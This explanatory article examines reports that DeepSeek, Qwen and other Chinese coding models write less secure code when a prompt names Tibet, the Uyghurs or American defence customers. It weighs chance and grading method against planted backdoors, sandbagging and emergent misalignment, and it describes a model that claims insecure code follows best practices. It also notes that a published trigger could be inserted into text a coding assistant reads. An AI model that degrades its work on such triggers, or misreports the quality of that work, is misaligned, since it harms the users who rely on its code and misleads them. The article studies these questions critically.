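# Sabotage or side effect: explaining why some AI models write less secure code in certain contexts

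## The question: why would a model write worse code for some customers?

Context-dependent code quality is a difference in the code an AI model writes for the same task when only irrelevant context changes, such as the customer's name. Since 2025, researchers have reported it in language models from Chinese developers, which wrote less secure programs when the prompt mentioned, for example, Tibet or an American defence contractor. Some people attribute the difference to sabotage by the developers and others to an accident of training, but some or all of it may come from how the researchers measured it.

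*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, gives a clear example. The researchers sent two prompts to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in January 2025. Both asked for the same payment software in PHP, a programming language for websites, but one also said that the code was "for a financial institution based in Tibet". The model returned secure code, ready for use, when the prompt didn't mention Tibet. When it did, the model returned invalid PHP that had secret values written directly into the source and read in users' data by an insecure method. The model still described this program as following "PayPal's best practices".

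A secret written into the source code (programmers call it "hard-coded") is a flaw because anyone who can read the file can read the secret, and every copy of the file contains it. In another example from the same report, the researchers used a longer prompt about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, to request a whole web application. The result had a sign-up form, a database of passwords and a panel for managing accounts, but no login check, so anyone who opened the admin panel's address could get in and see the users' data. The researchers ran the prompt several times and found severe flaws every time, while a request for a football fan club's website produced milder ones. In this debate, "worse code" mostly means code like this, which can look finished but still give strangers access.

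### Prompts, weights and chance

A model usually receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, followed by the user's request. A company that builds a coding assistant writes the system prompt once, and its software attaches it to every request, often out of the user's sight. CrowdStrike described the customer in the system prompt. It started with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added a type of organisation, a place or group, both, or neither. A trigger is a word or phrase whose presence is associated with a change in the model's behaviour, whether or not anyone intended that change. It would be normal for a firm to put its name and location in a system prompt, and if either were a trigger, it would be included with every request the firm made for code.

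DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines. The weights, or parameters, are the 671 billion numbers that training adjusted and that determine how the model responds. Developers of open-weight models usually don't release the training data. Open weights let CrowdStrike test the raw model instead of DeepSeek's app or online service, where extra filters might have interfered. They also make a model hard to trace. In a report on Chinese AI models written with another committee of the US Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's examples of American users include Airbnb, DoorDash and the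 owner of the coding tool Cursor.

A difference between two programs can also be due to chance. A model writes text one small piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece, and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The same prompt can therefore produce different programs, some secure and some not, so a single pair of programs like the PayPal example proves very little. Researchers have to compare vulnerability rates, the share of generated programs that a grader judges to contain a security flaw.

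A single pair of programs, one written with a trigger in the prompt and one without, is weak evidence. CrowdStrike found a vulnerability rate of 19% for DeepSeek-R1 with no trigger, and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. If each prompt is run once and the results are independent, the chance that only the Tibetan program has a flaw is 0.272 × 0.81, or about 22%. The chance that only the program without the trigger has one is 0.19 × 0.728, or about 14%. So even if the effect is real, when only one of the two programs is flawed, it will be the one without the trigger nearly four times in ten. This is why the researchers sent every prompt five times and used 50 coding tasks.

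The increase from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the starting rate. The report describes it as an increase of almost 50%, and a reader who takes that to mean percentage points will think the effect is about six times its actual size.

### Three ways to grade code

CrowdStrike collected 30,250 responses from each model, too many for a human to review, so it used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 of the responses on the same scale, and the judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of cases. An LLM judge can grade any code, including fragments that would never run, but an error rate of 9% is about as large as the effect being measured. If the judge errs equally often with and without the trigger,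 its errors only shrink the measured difference. The errors are a bigger problem if they correlate with the trigger, for example because the customer's name appears in the program's comments and influences the grade.

Static analysis, the older method, checks source code for known flaw patterns without running it. It can find a hard-coded password because the password has a recognisable form, and it gives the same result for the same file every time. A missing login check is harder to find because there is no bad line to match, so the tool would have to determine which pages should be private. Static analysis also tends to flag code that is harmless in context.

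The most direct test is to run the program and attack it. The AI company Hirundo did this with Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese firm Alibaba. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the applications that the model wrote for an American defence company and 59% of those for a Chinese one, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. The "19% more likely to be hackable" in Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, appears to be the same gap expressed as a ratio, since 70 divided by 59 is about 1.19. A successful attack is strong evidence that a program is insecure, but attacks find only the flaws they target, and a program too broken to start may pass as safe, depending on how the testers count it. Hirundo's prompts both named a customer, unlike the PayPal pair, so the mere presence of extra words can't explain the difference.

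### Where the behaviour could come from

Suppose the difference is real. It must have entered the model, or the system around it, at some stage.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, including public code. Much of that code is poor. If certain names or places tend to appear near poor code or in hostile writing, the model can learn the association without anyone choosing it.

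Fine-tuning comes next and uses a much smaller set of example answers, often including refusals. People write some of these answers and other models produce some. Training on answers from another model is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. A developer can use either stage to make a model helpful or to make it avoid certain subjects, and could in principle use either to teach it to write bad code in response to a cue.

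The last stage is serving, when the model answers real requests. The parameters no longer change, but the operator can add a hidden system prompt, filter the output, or run a compressed copy that needs less memory and works slightly less well. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so DeepSeek's serving arrangements can't explain CrowdStrike's results. That leaves training, but outsiders can't look up what happened there without the training data. A renamed derivative is even harder to trace, since whoever adapted the model may have fine-tuned it further.

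### Five explanations

The most mundane explanation is that the effect isn't real and only appears because of chance, an unreliable grader or a selective choice of results. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, found the result concerning but felt that the report might be cherry-picking, because it gave the 27% figure for one very specific scenario in Tibet and left readers to guess at the rest.

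Most of the alarm comes from the possibility that the developer, or someone else with access to training, intentionally made the model write flawed code under chosen conditions. The result would be a backdoor, a deliberately planted behaviour that stays dormant until its trigger appears.

A third possibility is that the worse code is a side effect of censorship training. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and censorship training extends this to topics a government restricts, teaching the model to change some answers as well as refuse others. A model trained this way might partly treat a harmless coding request as a forbidden subject because it mentions Tibet, and write worse code.

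Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, although nobody trained for it. On this account, the trigger brings out a general tendency towards harmful answers, which in a coding task means insecure code. CrowdStrike leaned towards this explanation. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its models specifically to produce insecure code, but said it lacked the information to determine the cause.

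In the capability loss explanation, the model writes worse code because the context makes the task harder, perhaps by being unusual or distracting. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a harmful tendency.

These accounts can overlap. The company's own suggestion combines two of them, with political training leading to emergent misalignment. The two differ in whether the model ends up with a tendency to do harm or only a reluctance to help.

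### Two senses of "deliberate"

Asking whether a flaw was deliberate can mean two things. The first is whether anyone at the developer intended it, which documents or witnesses could in principle settle. The second is whether the model represents the flaw as a flaw, meaning that its internal activity marks the code as insecure while it writes that code. This second question doesn't require a view on machine consciousness. If the model could also have written the secure version, it is sandbagging, which means performing below its ability.

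| Explanation | Did the developer intend the flaw? | Does the model represent the flaw as a flaw and write it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | No | No |
| Deliberate planting | Yes | Possibly |
| Side effect of censorship and refusal training | No | Possibly |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Possibly |
| Capability loss | No | No |

The second column separates planting from the other explanations, but the third doesn't divide them as cleanly. Even with a planted flaw, the model might write weak code after the trigger out of habit, as it answers a French question in French, without representing the code as weak. Censorship training could produce a model that holds back effort, or the conflict between helping and declining could disrupt the model's work. Under emergent misalignment, a model might write code that it represents as dangerous even though everyone involved wanted good code.

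Evidence on one question therefore doesn't carry over to the other. If researchers found a clear internal signal for "this is insecure" in DeepSeek-R1 while it wrote the Tibetan bank's payment code, they would learn something important about the model but very little about DeepSeek's staff. The model's own account doesn't help much either, because we would expect the same assurance about PayPal's best practices whether the model had missed the flaws or was concealing them.

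### Why the cause matters

For the bank, a hole in its payment system is equally bad whatever put it there. The cause matters for what to do next.

If the context distracts the model, the bank can take its name and location out of the system prompt at no cost. If the cause is a tendency left over from training, deleting one word may not be enough, because related words could trigger it too. A company with the weights could then retrain the model on secure code for the affected customers. A planted backdoor is worse, because outsiders don't know the full list of triggers and can't easily tell whether retraining has removed the behaviour or only the part that the tests reveal. In that case, it may be sensible to stop using the model. CrowdStrike's advice to test a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used applies in every case, since a generic benchmark is unlikely to mention the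 customer.

Whether someone could switch the behaviour on at will also depends on its cause. An attacker who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can arrange for it to appear. Nobody plans a side effect, but once a study has published the trigger, anyone who can insert it into the text a coding assistant reads could try to exploit it. At the rates for DeepSeek-R1, this would add only about eight flawed programs per hundred to the nineteen expected without the trigger.

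Finally, the explanation affects whether it is fair to accuse the developer of sabotage. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, told Politico that the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren judged such comments "not entirely justified" on narrow technical grounds. They fit only the explanation that the flaws were planted deliberately. A developer that trained its model to respect censorship rules without checking how this affected code for Tibetan banks may well deserve blame, but for carelessness rather than sabotage.

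The US government has acted before this question has been answered. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The department's reasons include the risk that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data, which would be a concern even if DeepSeek turned out to write equally good code for everyone.

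## Three studies that report the effect

Three companies have published measurements of how code quality in Chinese models changes with context. CrowdStrike released its results for DeepSeek-R1 in September and November 2025. Booz Allen, a technology contractor for the US government, covered four newer Chinese models and one American one in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports Hirundo's study of Qwen3-Coder. The companies picked different customers, requested different programs and counted flaws differently, so a 19% figure from one and a 130% figure from another may not be comparable.

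### Groups that Beijing disfavours

CrowdStrike assembled its system prompts from two lists. One held 24 descriptions of a customer or setting, from "a healthcare provider" to "a cybersecurity company tracking Chinese hackers". Thirteen described particular organisations, including CrowdStrike. The other held eight places, groups and disputes: the USA, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea disputes, the Uyghurs, the Islamic State and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

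Either part of the prompt could be left empty, so combining every option would give 225 versions, but the researchers used 121. CrowdStrike doesn't explain the figure. One guess is that the 13 particular organisations were never combined with a place or group. The 11 general descriptions or none, combined with the eight places and groups or none, would then give 12 × 9 = 108 versions, and the 13 organisations on their own would bring the total to 121.

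Each customer description was paired with all fifty coding tasks, which came from ten areas of security such as cryptography and database access. Running each pair five times produced 250 answers per description and 30,250 per model. If the judge scored every answer, the 27.2% vulnerability rate for an industrial control system in Tibet represents just 68 of 250 programs.

CrowdStrike also reports an F1 score of 0.89 for its LLM judge. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (of the programs the judge called vulnerable, the share the human checker also called vulnerable) and recall (of the programs the human called vulnerable, the share the judge also called vulnerable). It is useful here because a judge can have high accuracy without finding any vulnerable programs. If 19% of programs are vulnerable, a judge that calls every program secure will be right 81% of the time, but its recall and F1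 will be zero. A score of 0.89 means that CrowdStrike's judge could identify vulnerable programs, at least in a sample of 85.

The researchers gave the same prompts to models from other developers and published some results for two unnamed Western open-weight models. One has 70 billion parameters. The other has 120 billion, is newer than DeepSeek-R1, and is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With no trigger in the prompt, newer models and reasoning models wrote more secure code, as one would expect. But CrowdStrike doesn't give the Western models' vulnerability rates with the triggers, so readers can't tell whether mentioning Tibet changes those models' code too.

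CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made by training an existing model on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that this model mostly behaved like the full R1 and often reacted more strongly to the triggers, though the company gives no figures for this model with the triggers either. If the finding holds, whatever causes the difference may be able to pass from one model to another through answers alone.

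CrowdStrike names Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet as triggers that led to "significantly less secure code", but gives a vulnerability rate for only one of the combinations, the Tibetan control system. The web application for Uyghurs came from a follow-up study, whose prompt contained several triggers at once. In addition to the missing login check, 35% of the versions stored passwords with insecure hashing or none at all. (Hashing turns a password into a scrambled value that is hard to reverse, so a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords.) CrowdStrike doesn't say how many versions it generated or how often the football fan club's website had the same problem, so the follow-up is better read as an example of the effect than as a measurement of its size.

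### The September figures and the two baselines

The first numbers from this research, published two months earlier in the Washington Post, were more dramatic. Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025) dates the Post article to 16 September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that 22.8% of DeepSeek's programs for running an industrial control system had flaws, rising to 42.1% when the request came on behalf of the Islamic State.

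This leaves two baselines, 22.8% in September and 19% in November. Neither CrowdStrike nor the press coverage explains the difference. The November figure is for prompts without any trigger words. Tom's Hardware describes the September figure as the rate for industrial control systems, and "for an industrial control system" is one of the 24 descriptions on CrowdStrike's list. So 22.8% may well be the rate when the prompt mentions the control system but no place or group. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since 57 programs out of 250 is exactly 22.8%, just as 68 out of 250 is exactly 27.2%.

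If that is right, and both figures come from the same set of runs, telling the model that the code is for a control system raises the vulnerability rate from 19% to 22.8%, and adding "based in Tibet" raises it to 27.2%. Tibet would then account for 4.4 percentage points of the increase, and the other 3.8 would come from a phrase with no political content. Measured from the 22.8% rate, the relative increase from adding Tibet would be 19%, compared with the "almost 50%" CrowdStrike reported.

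This reading is uncertain because The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* describes the 23% as the rate for "standard responses", which sounds more like a general baseline. If it is one, CrowdStrike may have repeated the experiment or changed its grading between September and November.

The Islamic State figure, at 19.3 points above the control-system rate, is the largest CrowdStrike has released and the hardest to attribute to specifically Chinese politics. Western governments oppose the group too, and Western models refuse requests related to terrorism, as The Decoder points out. DeepSeek refused 61% of the Islamic State requests, so the 42.1% probably covers only the minority it answered.

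Tom's Hardware reports that the most secure code in the September tests went to American customers. This isn't what one would expect if Chinese models write worse code for whoever Beijing regards as an opponent.

### American government customers

Booz Allen tested five models in May 2026 and, unlike CrowdStrike, found that most of the Chinese ones wrote worse code for an American government customer. The Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, MiniMax's M2.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The American model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

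Booz Allen borrowed much of its design from CrowdStrike. The system prompt starts with the same words, and the PayPal task and the Tibetan financial institution both reappear. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists eight tasks. In four, the model writes a program from scratch, in three it adds a feature to an existing program, and in one it looks for ten flaws that the researchers planted in an application of about 700 lines.

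The researchers used 27 versions of the system prompt, including ones for a US federal agency, an American bank, a Chinese government agency and a Taiwan independence group, and a plain version with no customer. Four more name deliberately neutral customers: a football fan club, a personal blog, a hobby photographer and a local restaurant. These improve on CrowdStrike's design because naming any customer makes the prompt longer and more specific, and the neutral customers show how much that alone affects the code. However, the headline comparison is between the federal agency and the plain prompt, so it can't separate the effect of the US government from the effect of naming any customer.

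The size of the study is a little unclear. The main report refers to "more than 2,800 trials", while the Booz Allen appendix counts 3,389 test runs. The researchers scored only 1,016 of those runs for vulnerabilities, and the appendix attributes the rest to refusals. That is an average of about 200 scored programs per model, across all tasks, customers and languages. The researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times, but most combinations can't have had many repeats, because five models, eight tasks, 27 prompts and two languages make 2,160 combinations. The published findings use only the English prompts.

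For the federal agency, Booz Allen reports these changes from the plain prompt:

- Qwen3-Coder: 130% more vulnerable
- MiniMax M2.5: 20% more
- DeepSeek V4-Pro: 5% more
- Kimi K2.5: no change
- Claude Opus 4.6: 18% less

The percentages are changes in an aggregate vulnerability score, not in the share of programs with a flaw. The score can rise because more programs have a flaw, because the flawed programs have more flaws each, or because the flaws are more serious. A 130% increase means that Qwen3-Coder's score for the federal agency was 2.3 times its baseline, but readers can't convert this into percentage points without knowing what share of programs had flaws at baseline.

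Booz Allen accurately summarises the result as three of four Chinese models writing more vulnerable code for the US government, but most of the evidence is about Qwen3-Coder. One of the three is DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 5%, and the gap between Qwen3-Coder and all the other models is much larger than the gap between the other Chinese models and zero.

Claude's improvement suggests what a careful programmer might do with the same information. A federal agency is an obvious target for hackers, so there is reason to write safer code when a prompt mentions one. By that standard, even Kimi's lack of change could count as a small failure, though a single American model is a weak basis for comparison.

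The study also used longer system prompts that gave the model a background story. The American one describes a software engineer at a US defence contractor whose code "undergoes rigorous security review" and must meet several security standards. The neutral one says only that the model is a senior software engineer and should build the project. Comparing these two would change both the customer and the demand for security. The federal agency result seems to avoid this problem, since the Booz Allen appendix labels it as a comparison with the single-phrase prompt. Some doubt remains because the chart's title calls the federal agency a "persona", the appendix's name for the background stories.

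### Attacks on running applications

Hirundo's study is narrower than the other two and easier to interpret. Hirundo tested one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a compact version of Alibaba's coding model. The task was always to write a web service where people register, log in and store a secret, and only the phrase about the customer in the system prompt changed.

The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark built by ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar to test whether models can write secure server software. BaxBench starts each application a model writes and runs ready-made attacks against it. Its public leaderboard counts only applications that also pass a full test of whether they work. Hirundo dropped that requirement because a model this small would fail it most of the time. According to Luria, every application Hirundo counted as hackable was a live service that could register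 users and log them in.

The researchers generated 190 applications each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers. Half of the neutral prompts named no one, and the other half named the football fan club from Booz Allen's list. The researchers counted an application as "hackable" if at least one attack succeeded. Separately, they checked whether any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets.

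The most widely reported figures, 70% for the American contractor and 59% for the Chinese one, are rates of hackable applications. The Hong Kong result is a rate of leaking applications, which Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, puts at almost 47% for the democracy group and about 37% for the neutral customers. The leak is a failure of access control, where the program checks that a user has logged in but not that the secret belongs to that user. Fixing it takes one extra condition, which the model sometimes left out.

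Hirundo then added an instruction to follow security advice and avoid common vulnerabilities, and generated another 70 applications for the American contractor and 70 for each of the two neutral prompts. Attacks succeeded against 74% of the American contractor's applications and 59% of the neutral ones, so the instruction didn't close the gap. The American contractor's rate had been 70% without the instruction, but with only 70 applications, the rise to 74% is far too small to suggest that the instruction made the code less secure.

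All three gaps were statistically significant in Hirundo's tests, but the uncertainty is large. If each application counts as an independent draw, the standard formula for the difference between two proportions gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 21 percentage points for the two defence contractors. The interval for the Hong Kong leaks is similar, and the one for the security instruction runs from about 2 points to nearly 30. The data are therefore consistent with anything from an effect so small that few customers would notice it to a serious one.

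The three gaps don't share a comparison group either. Hirundo compares the American contractor with the Chinese one in the first test and with neutral customers in the test with the security instruction. The Hong Kong group's result also uses the neutral customers for comparison, but it counts only leaks. Each comparison is reasonable on its own, but they can't be combined into a single ranking of customers.

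The choice of task is a more serious limit. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that, according to Hirundo's appendix, the researchers chose this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. They also chose the American and Hong Kong customers as extreme cases. Qwen3-Coder's 11-point gap is therefore a poor estimate for an average coding request, because it was measured on a task where the difference already looked large.

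Hirundo's grading, however, is the strongest of the three studies. Hirundo also ran Semgrep, a popular static analysis tool, on 1,840 of the applications, using a set of rules from Meta. Antipov reports that Semgrep flagged two of them, while BaxBench's attacks succeeded against 1,144. This result applies to that set of rules, not to Semgrep in general, but a study that relied on the same scan would have found almost no flaws for any customer, and so no difference between customers.

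The code was also bad for everyone. Uren (2026) noted in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that a model that fails more than 50% of the time even at its best needs other checks around it, whoever the customer is.

### What the companies say about the cause

None of the three companies presents evidence that a developer planted the flaws. Their language differs a great deal, though.

CrowdStrike is the most cautious, and offers emergent misalignment only as a possible explanation. Chinese regulations require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have added steps to its training to comply. The model may then have learned to associate names like Falun Gong with something bad, and this association may make it behave badly when the names appear in a request for code.

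Booz Allen writes that "we do not have proof that code flaws are intentionally introduced". It attributes the risk to training data shaped by Chinese information controls and to the methods developers use to steer a model's answers. But it also says that ordinary tools can't catch "this level of tradecraft", a word for spies' techniques, and it refers in the report's appendix to "sandbagged code", which implies that the model could have done better. A reader could easily think that Booz Allen had found sabotage.

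The report also says that the models didn't insert backdoors, meaning secret ways into the finished program, such as a hidden password. This doesn't rule out a backdoor in the model itself, which is a different thing.

Luria makes the strongest claims, describing the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors" and mentioning sleeper agents, AI safety researchers' term for models that behave normally until a trigger appears. He also claims to have proved that the weakness is in Qwen3-Coder's weights, because the three gaps disappeared in an altered version of the model. But the anoni.net community reports that, according to Hirundo's own appendix, the study can't establish whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Uren also noticed that Luria's account doesn't match the earlier research, since CrowdStrike had suggested that the effect was an unintended result of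 training.

Hirundo and CrowdStrike disagree less than the wording suggests. Hirundo's claim that the weakness is in the weights is compatible with CrowdStrike's guess about the cause, since a weakness can be there because someone planted it or because training went wrong.

### What they sell, and who has replied

All three publishers have something to gain from the finding. CrowdStrike sells a cybersecurity platform, Falcon, and ends its article by inviting readers to try it for free. But readers can follow the article's advice without buying anything or giving up DeepSeek.

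Booz Allen wants the US government to ban Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure, and to help make American models the global default. The company earns its money from American defence and civil agencies, and it uses the report to advertise its ability to test foreign models. It compares the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications companies whose equipment the US has spent billions of dollars removing.

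Hirundo has the most direct commercial interest in its results. It evaluates and modifies open-weight models for companies that want to use them, and the altered Qwen3-Coder is an example of this service, which it calls "Westernization". Uren recommended treating the research with skepticism for this reason. Anyone can download the altered model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, so outsiders can at least test it.

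A commercial interest affects which results a company is likely to publish, though it doesn't make a measurement wrong. A finding of no difference would have left Hirundo with nothing to fix and Booz Allen with much less to warn about.

DeepSeek hadn't answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware covered the story, and Booz Allen's report contains no response from any of the five developers. As of 1 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no response from the Qwen team and no third-party replication of Hirundo's study, although Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on the study's conclusions. At least one attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result has failed, according to *gersonkroiz's Shortform*.

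### The size of the effect

The table below gives each change in percentage points and as a share of the starting value. The second row combines CrowdStrike's September and November figures, on the assumption that both come from the same runs. Hirundo calculated its relative changes before rounding, so they differ slightly from what the rounded rates would give.

| Study and model | Comparison | Rates | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
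|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | Control system in Tibet vs no trigger | 27.2% vs 19% | +8.2 | +43% |
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | Control system in Tibet vs control system alone | 27.2% vs 22.8% | +4.4 | +19% |
| CrowdStrike's September figures, from Tom's Hardware | Control system for the Islamic State vs control system alone | 42.1% vs 22.8% | +19.3 | +85% |
| Booz Allen, Qwen3-Coder | US federal agency vs no customer | Score only | Unknown | +130% |
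| Booz Allen, MiniMax M2.5 | US federal agency vs no customer | Score only | Unknown | +20% |
| Booz Allen, DeepSeek V4-Pro | US federal agency vs no customer | Score only | Unknown | +5% |
| Booz Allen, Kimi K2.5 | US federal agency vs no customer | Score only | Unknown | 0% |
| Booz Allen, Claude Opus 4.6 | US federal agency vs no customer | Score only | Unknown | −18% |
| Hirundo (Luria), Qwen3-Coder | Hackable: US vs Chinese defence contractor | 70% vs 59% | +11 | +19% |
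| Hirundo (Luria), Qwen3-Coder | Leaks secrets: Hong Kong democracy group vs neutral | 47% vs 37% | +10 | +28% |
| Hirundo (Luria), Qwen3-Coder with security instruction | Hackable: US defence contractor vs neutral | 74% vs 59% | +15 | +27% |

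## The case that there is no effect to explain

A sceptic can accept every rate the three companies published and still doubt that the customer's name made the code worse. Most of the gaps are around ten percentage points and are based on a few hundred programs each, so some could be due to chance. Others could come from how the code was graded, or from the model answering a different mix of requests for different customers.

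### Chance and the number of comparisons

With 250 programs for each customer description, CrowdStrike's two published rates for DeepSeek-R1 correspond to about 48 flawed programs with no trigger in the prompt and 68 for the control system in Tibet. If the trigger made no difference, both samples would share one underlying rate, and the best estimate of it would be the average, 23.1%. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone produces, would then be

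√(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The observed gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 times as large. Statisticians call this ratio z. A z of 2.2 gives a p-value of about 0.03, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big, in one direction or the other, about 3% of the time.

This would be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 if CrowdStrike had tested only Tibetan control systems. But it tested 121 descriptions, which allows 120 comparisons with the plain prompt. If none of the descriptions had an effect, we would still expect about six to cross the threshold, three by looking worse and three by looking better. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0004 here. A description would need a vulnerability rate of roughly 33% to pass,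 and the rate for the Tibetan control system is well below that. CrowdStrike says that several descriptions produced statistically significant changes, but it doesn't say how many, which test it used or whether it made any correction.

All 120 comparisons also share the same 250 plain programs. If those happened to be a little better than usual, the programs for every customer would look worse by comparison.

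The repeated runs weaken the result further. Five runs of one task aren't five separate pieces of evidence about coding in general, because a model that leaves out a check on one run will probably leave it out on the next. The 20 extra flawed programs for Tibet could come from as few as four of the 50 tasks, if the model failed on all five runs with the trigger and on none without it. If the trigger had no effect, four tasks that changed would all change in the same direction one time in eight. The extra flaws are probably spread over more than four tasks, and using the same tasks for both prompts makes the comparison stronger because differences in difficulty cancel out. But readers can't check the spread without results for each task.

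However, CrowdStrike probably has the data to rule out chance. If it combined Tibet with each of the general customer descriptions, as the design suggests, it has about 3,000 programs written for prompts that mention Tibet instead of 250. That is enough to detect a gap of even three percentage points. The triggers it names (Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet) are also obviously related, which would be unusual if they came from random errors. Publishing the pooled rates would settle whether chance explains the DeepSeek-R1 result.

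Hirundo's main result is about equally surprising. The gap between the two defence contractors (70% and 59%, with 190 applications each) has a z of about 2.25 and a p-value of about 0.025. The other two gaps that Luria reports have similar p-values, and none of the three quite meets the threshold of about 0.017 that corrects for three comparisons. But each gap comes from a separate set of applications, so three independent results like these would be a remarkable coincidence if Hirundo had chosen exactly these comparisons in advance.

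It isn't clear that there is an effect to explain. The main experiment covers four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw, which allows 12 pairwise comparisons, and the headline results use two of them. Hirundo had also picked the task that showed the clearest gap in a small trial. That choice limits how far the result applies to other tasks, and if the 190 applications per customer include any from the trial, it also inflates the gap.

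### A replication that found no difference

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh describe their failed attempt to reproduce the DeepSeek result in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They did the work under Neel Nanda in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They had hoped to reproduce the behaviour so that they could study it as a realistic case of misalignment.

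They first repeated the original method on a smaller scale, running 20 coding tasks five times under each of three conditions: two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control. An LLM judge scored the programs from 1 to 5, and they saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

The judge might have been the problem, so the researchers replaced its scale with yes-or-no questions suited to each task. For a program that looks up users in a database, one question was whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The triggers still made no noticeable difference.

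Kroiz and Singh next ran a test without an LLM judge. They used coding prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that Meta and CrowdStrike built, and a static analysis tool graded the resulting code. They ran 282 samples with the two triggers and the control, and again found no difference.

The researchers also tested whether the triggers made DeepSeek-R1 a worse programmer in general. They used competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench and their own problems in the style of SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in existing software. The model solved them normally, even when the researchers made the context much more provocative than anything in the original study. One prompt described a fictional company that supplied control systems for water treatment, promoted Falun Gong's ideology and wanted to take over all its Chinese competitors. DeepSeek-R1 started to refuse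 only when the researchers added that the company was affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group".

This is more thorough than most failed replications, but it was too small to show that the effect doesn't exist. The relevant quantity is power, the probability that a study detects an effect that is really there. To have 80% power to detect a rise from 19% to 27.2%, a study needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 0.082² ≈ 410

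programs per condition. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 20 tasks and five runs, Kroiz and Singh had 100 programs per condition, which gives a power of about 28%. They would have missed a real effect of this size nearly three times out of four. The CyberSecEval test does better, with a power of about 64% if there were 282 samples per condition and a similar baseline rate, though its static analysis tool may have been blind to many of the flaws. A gap of 17 points or more would probably have shown up even in the test with 100 programs.

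A commenter also noticed a high baseline in the test with the 1-to-5 scale. When the prompt contained no trigger, the judge called 85% of the programs vulnerable, compared with 19% in the original study of the same model. The commenter first suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the judge was marking secure code as vulnerable, but after reading the programs concluded that the judge was right and DeepSeek-R1 was writing insecure code most of the time. Kroiz, who had counted any score of 3 or above as vulnerable, replied that the tasks or the judge's instructions might still be at fault.

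A baseline of 85% leaves little room for a trigger to make things worse. If a trigger multiplied the odds of a flaw by about 1.6, as in the Tibetan case, the vulnerability rate would rise only from 85% to 90%, and a study with 100 programs per condition would detect that increase about one time in five. Kroiz and Singh acknowledged that their approach might explain the failure, since they had no background in security and the original article left out many details of the experiment.

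### How much the grader matters

Two teams tested the same model with different tasks and different judges and found vulnerability rates of 19% and 85%, a difference eight times the Tibetan gap. A vulnerability rate therefore depends as much on the tasks and the judge as on the model. But a false gap between customers would appear only if the customer's name affected the judge's ratings.

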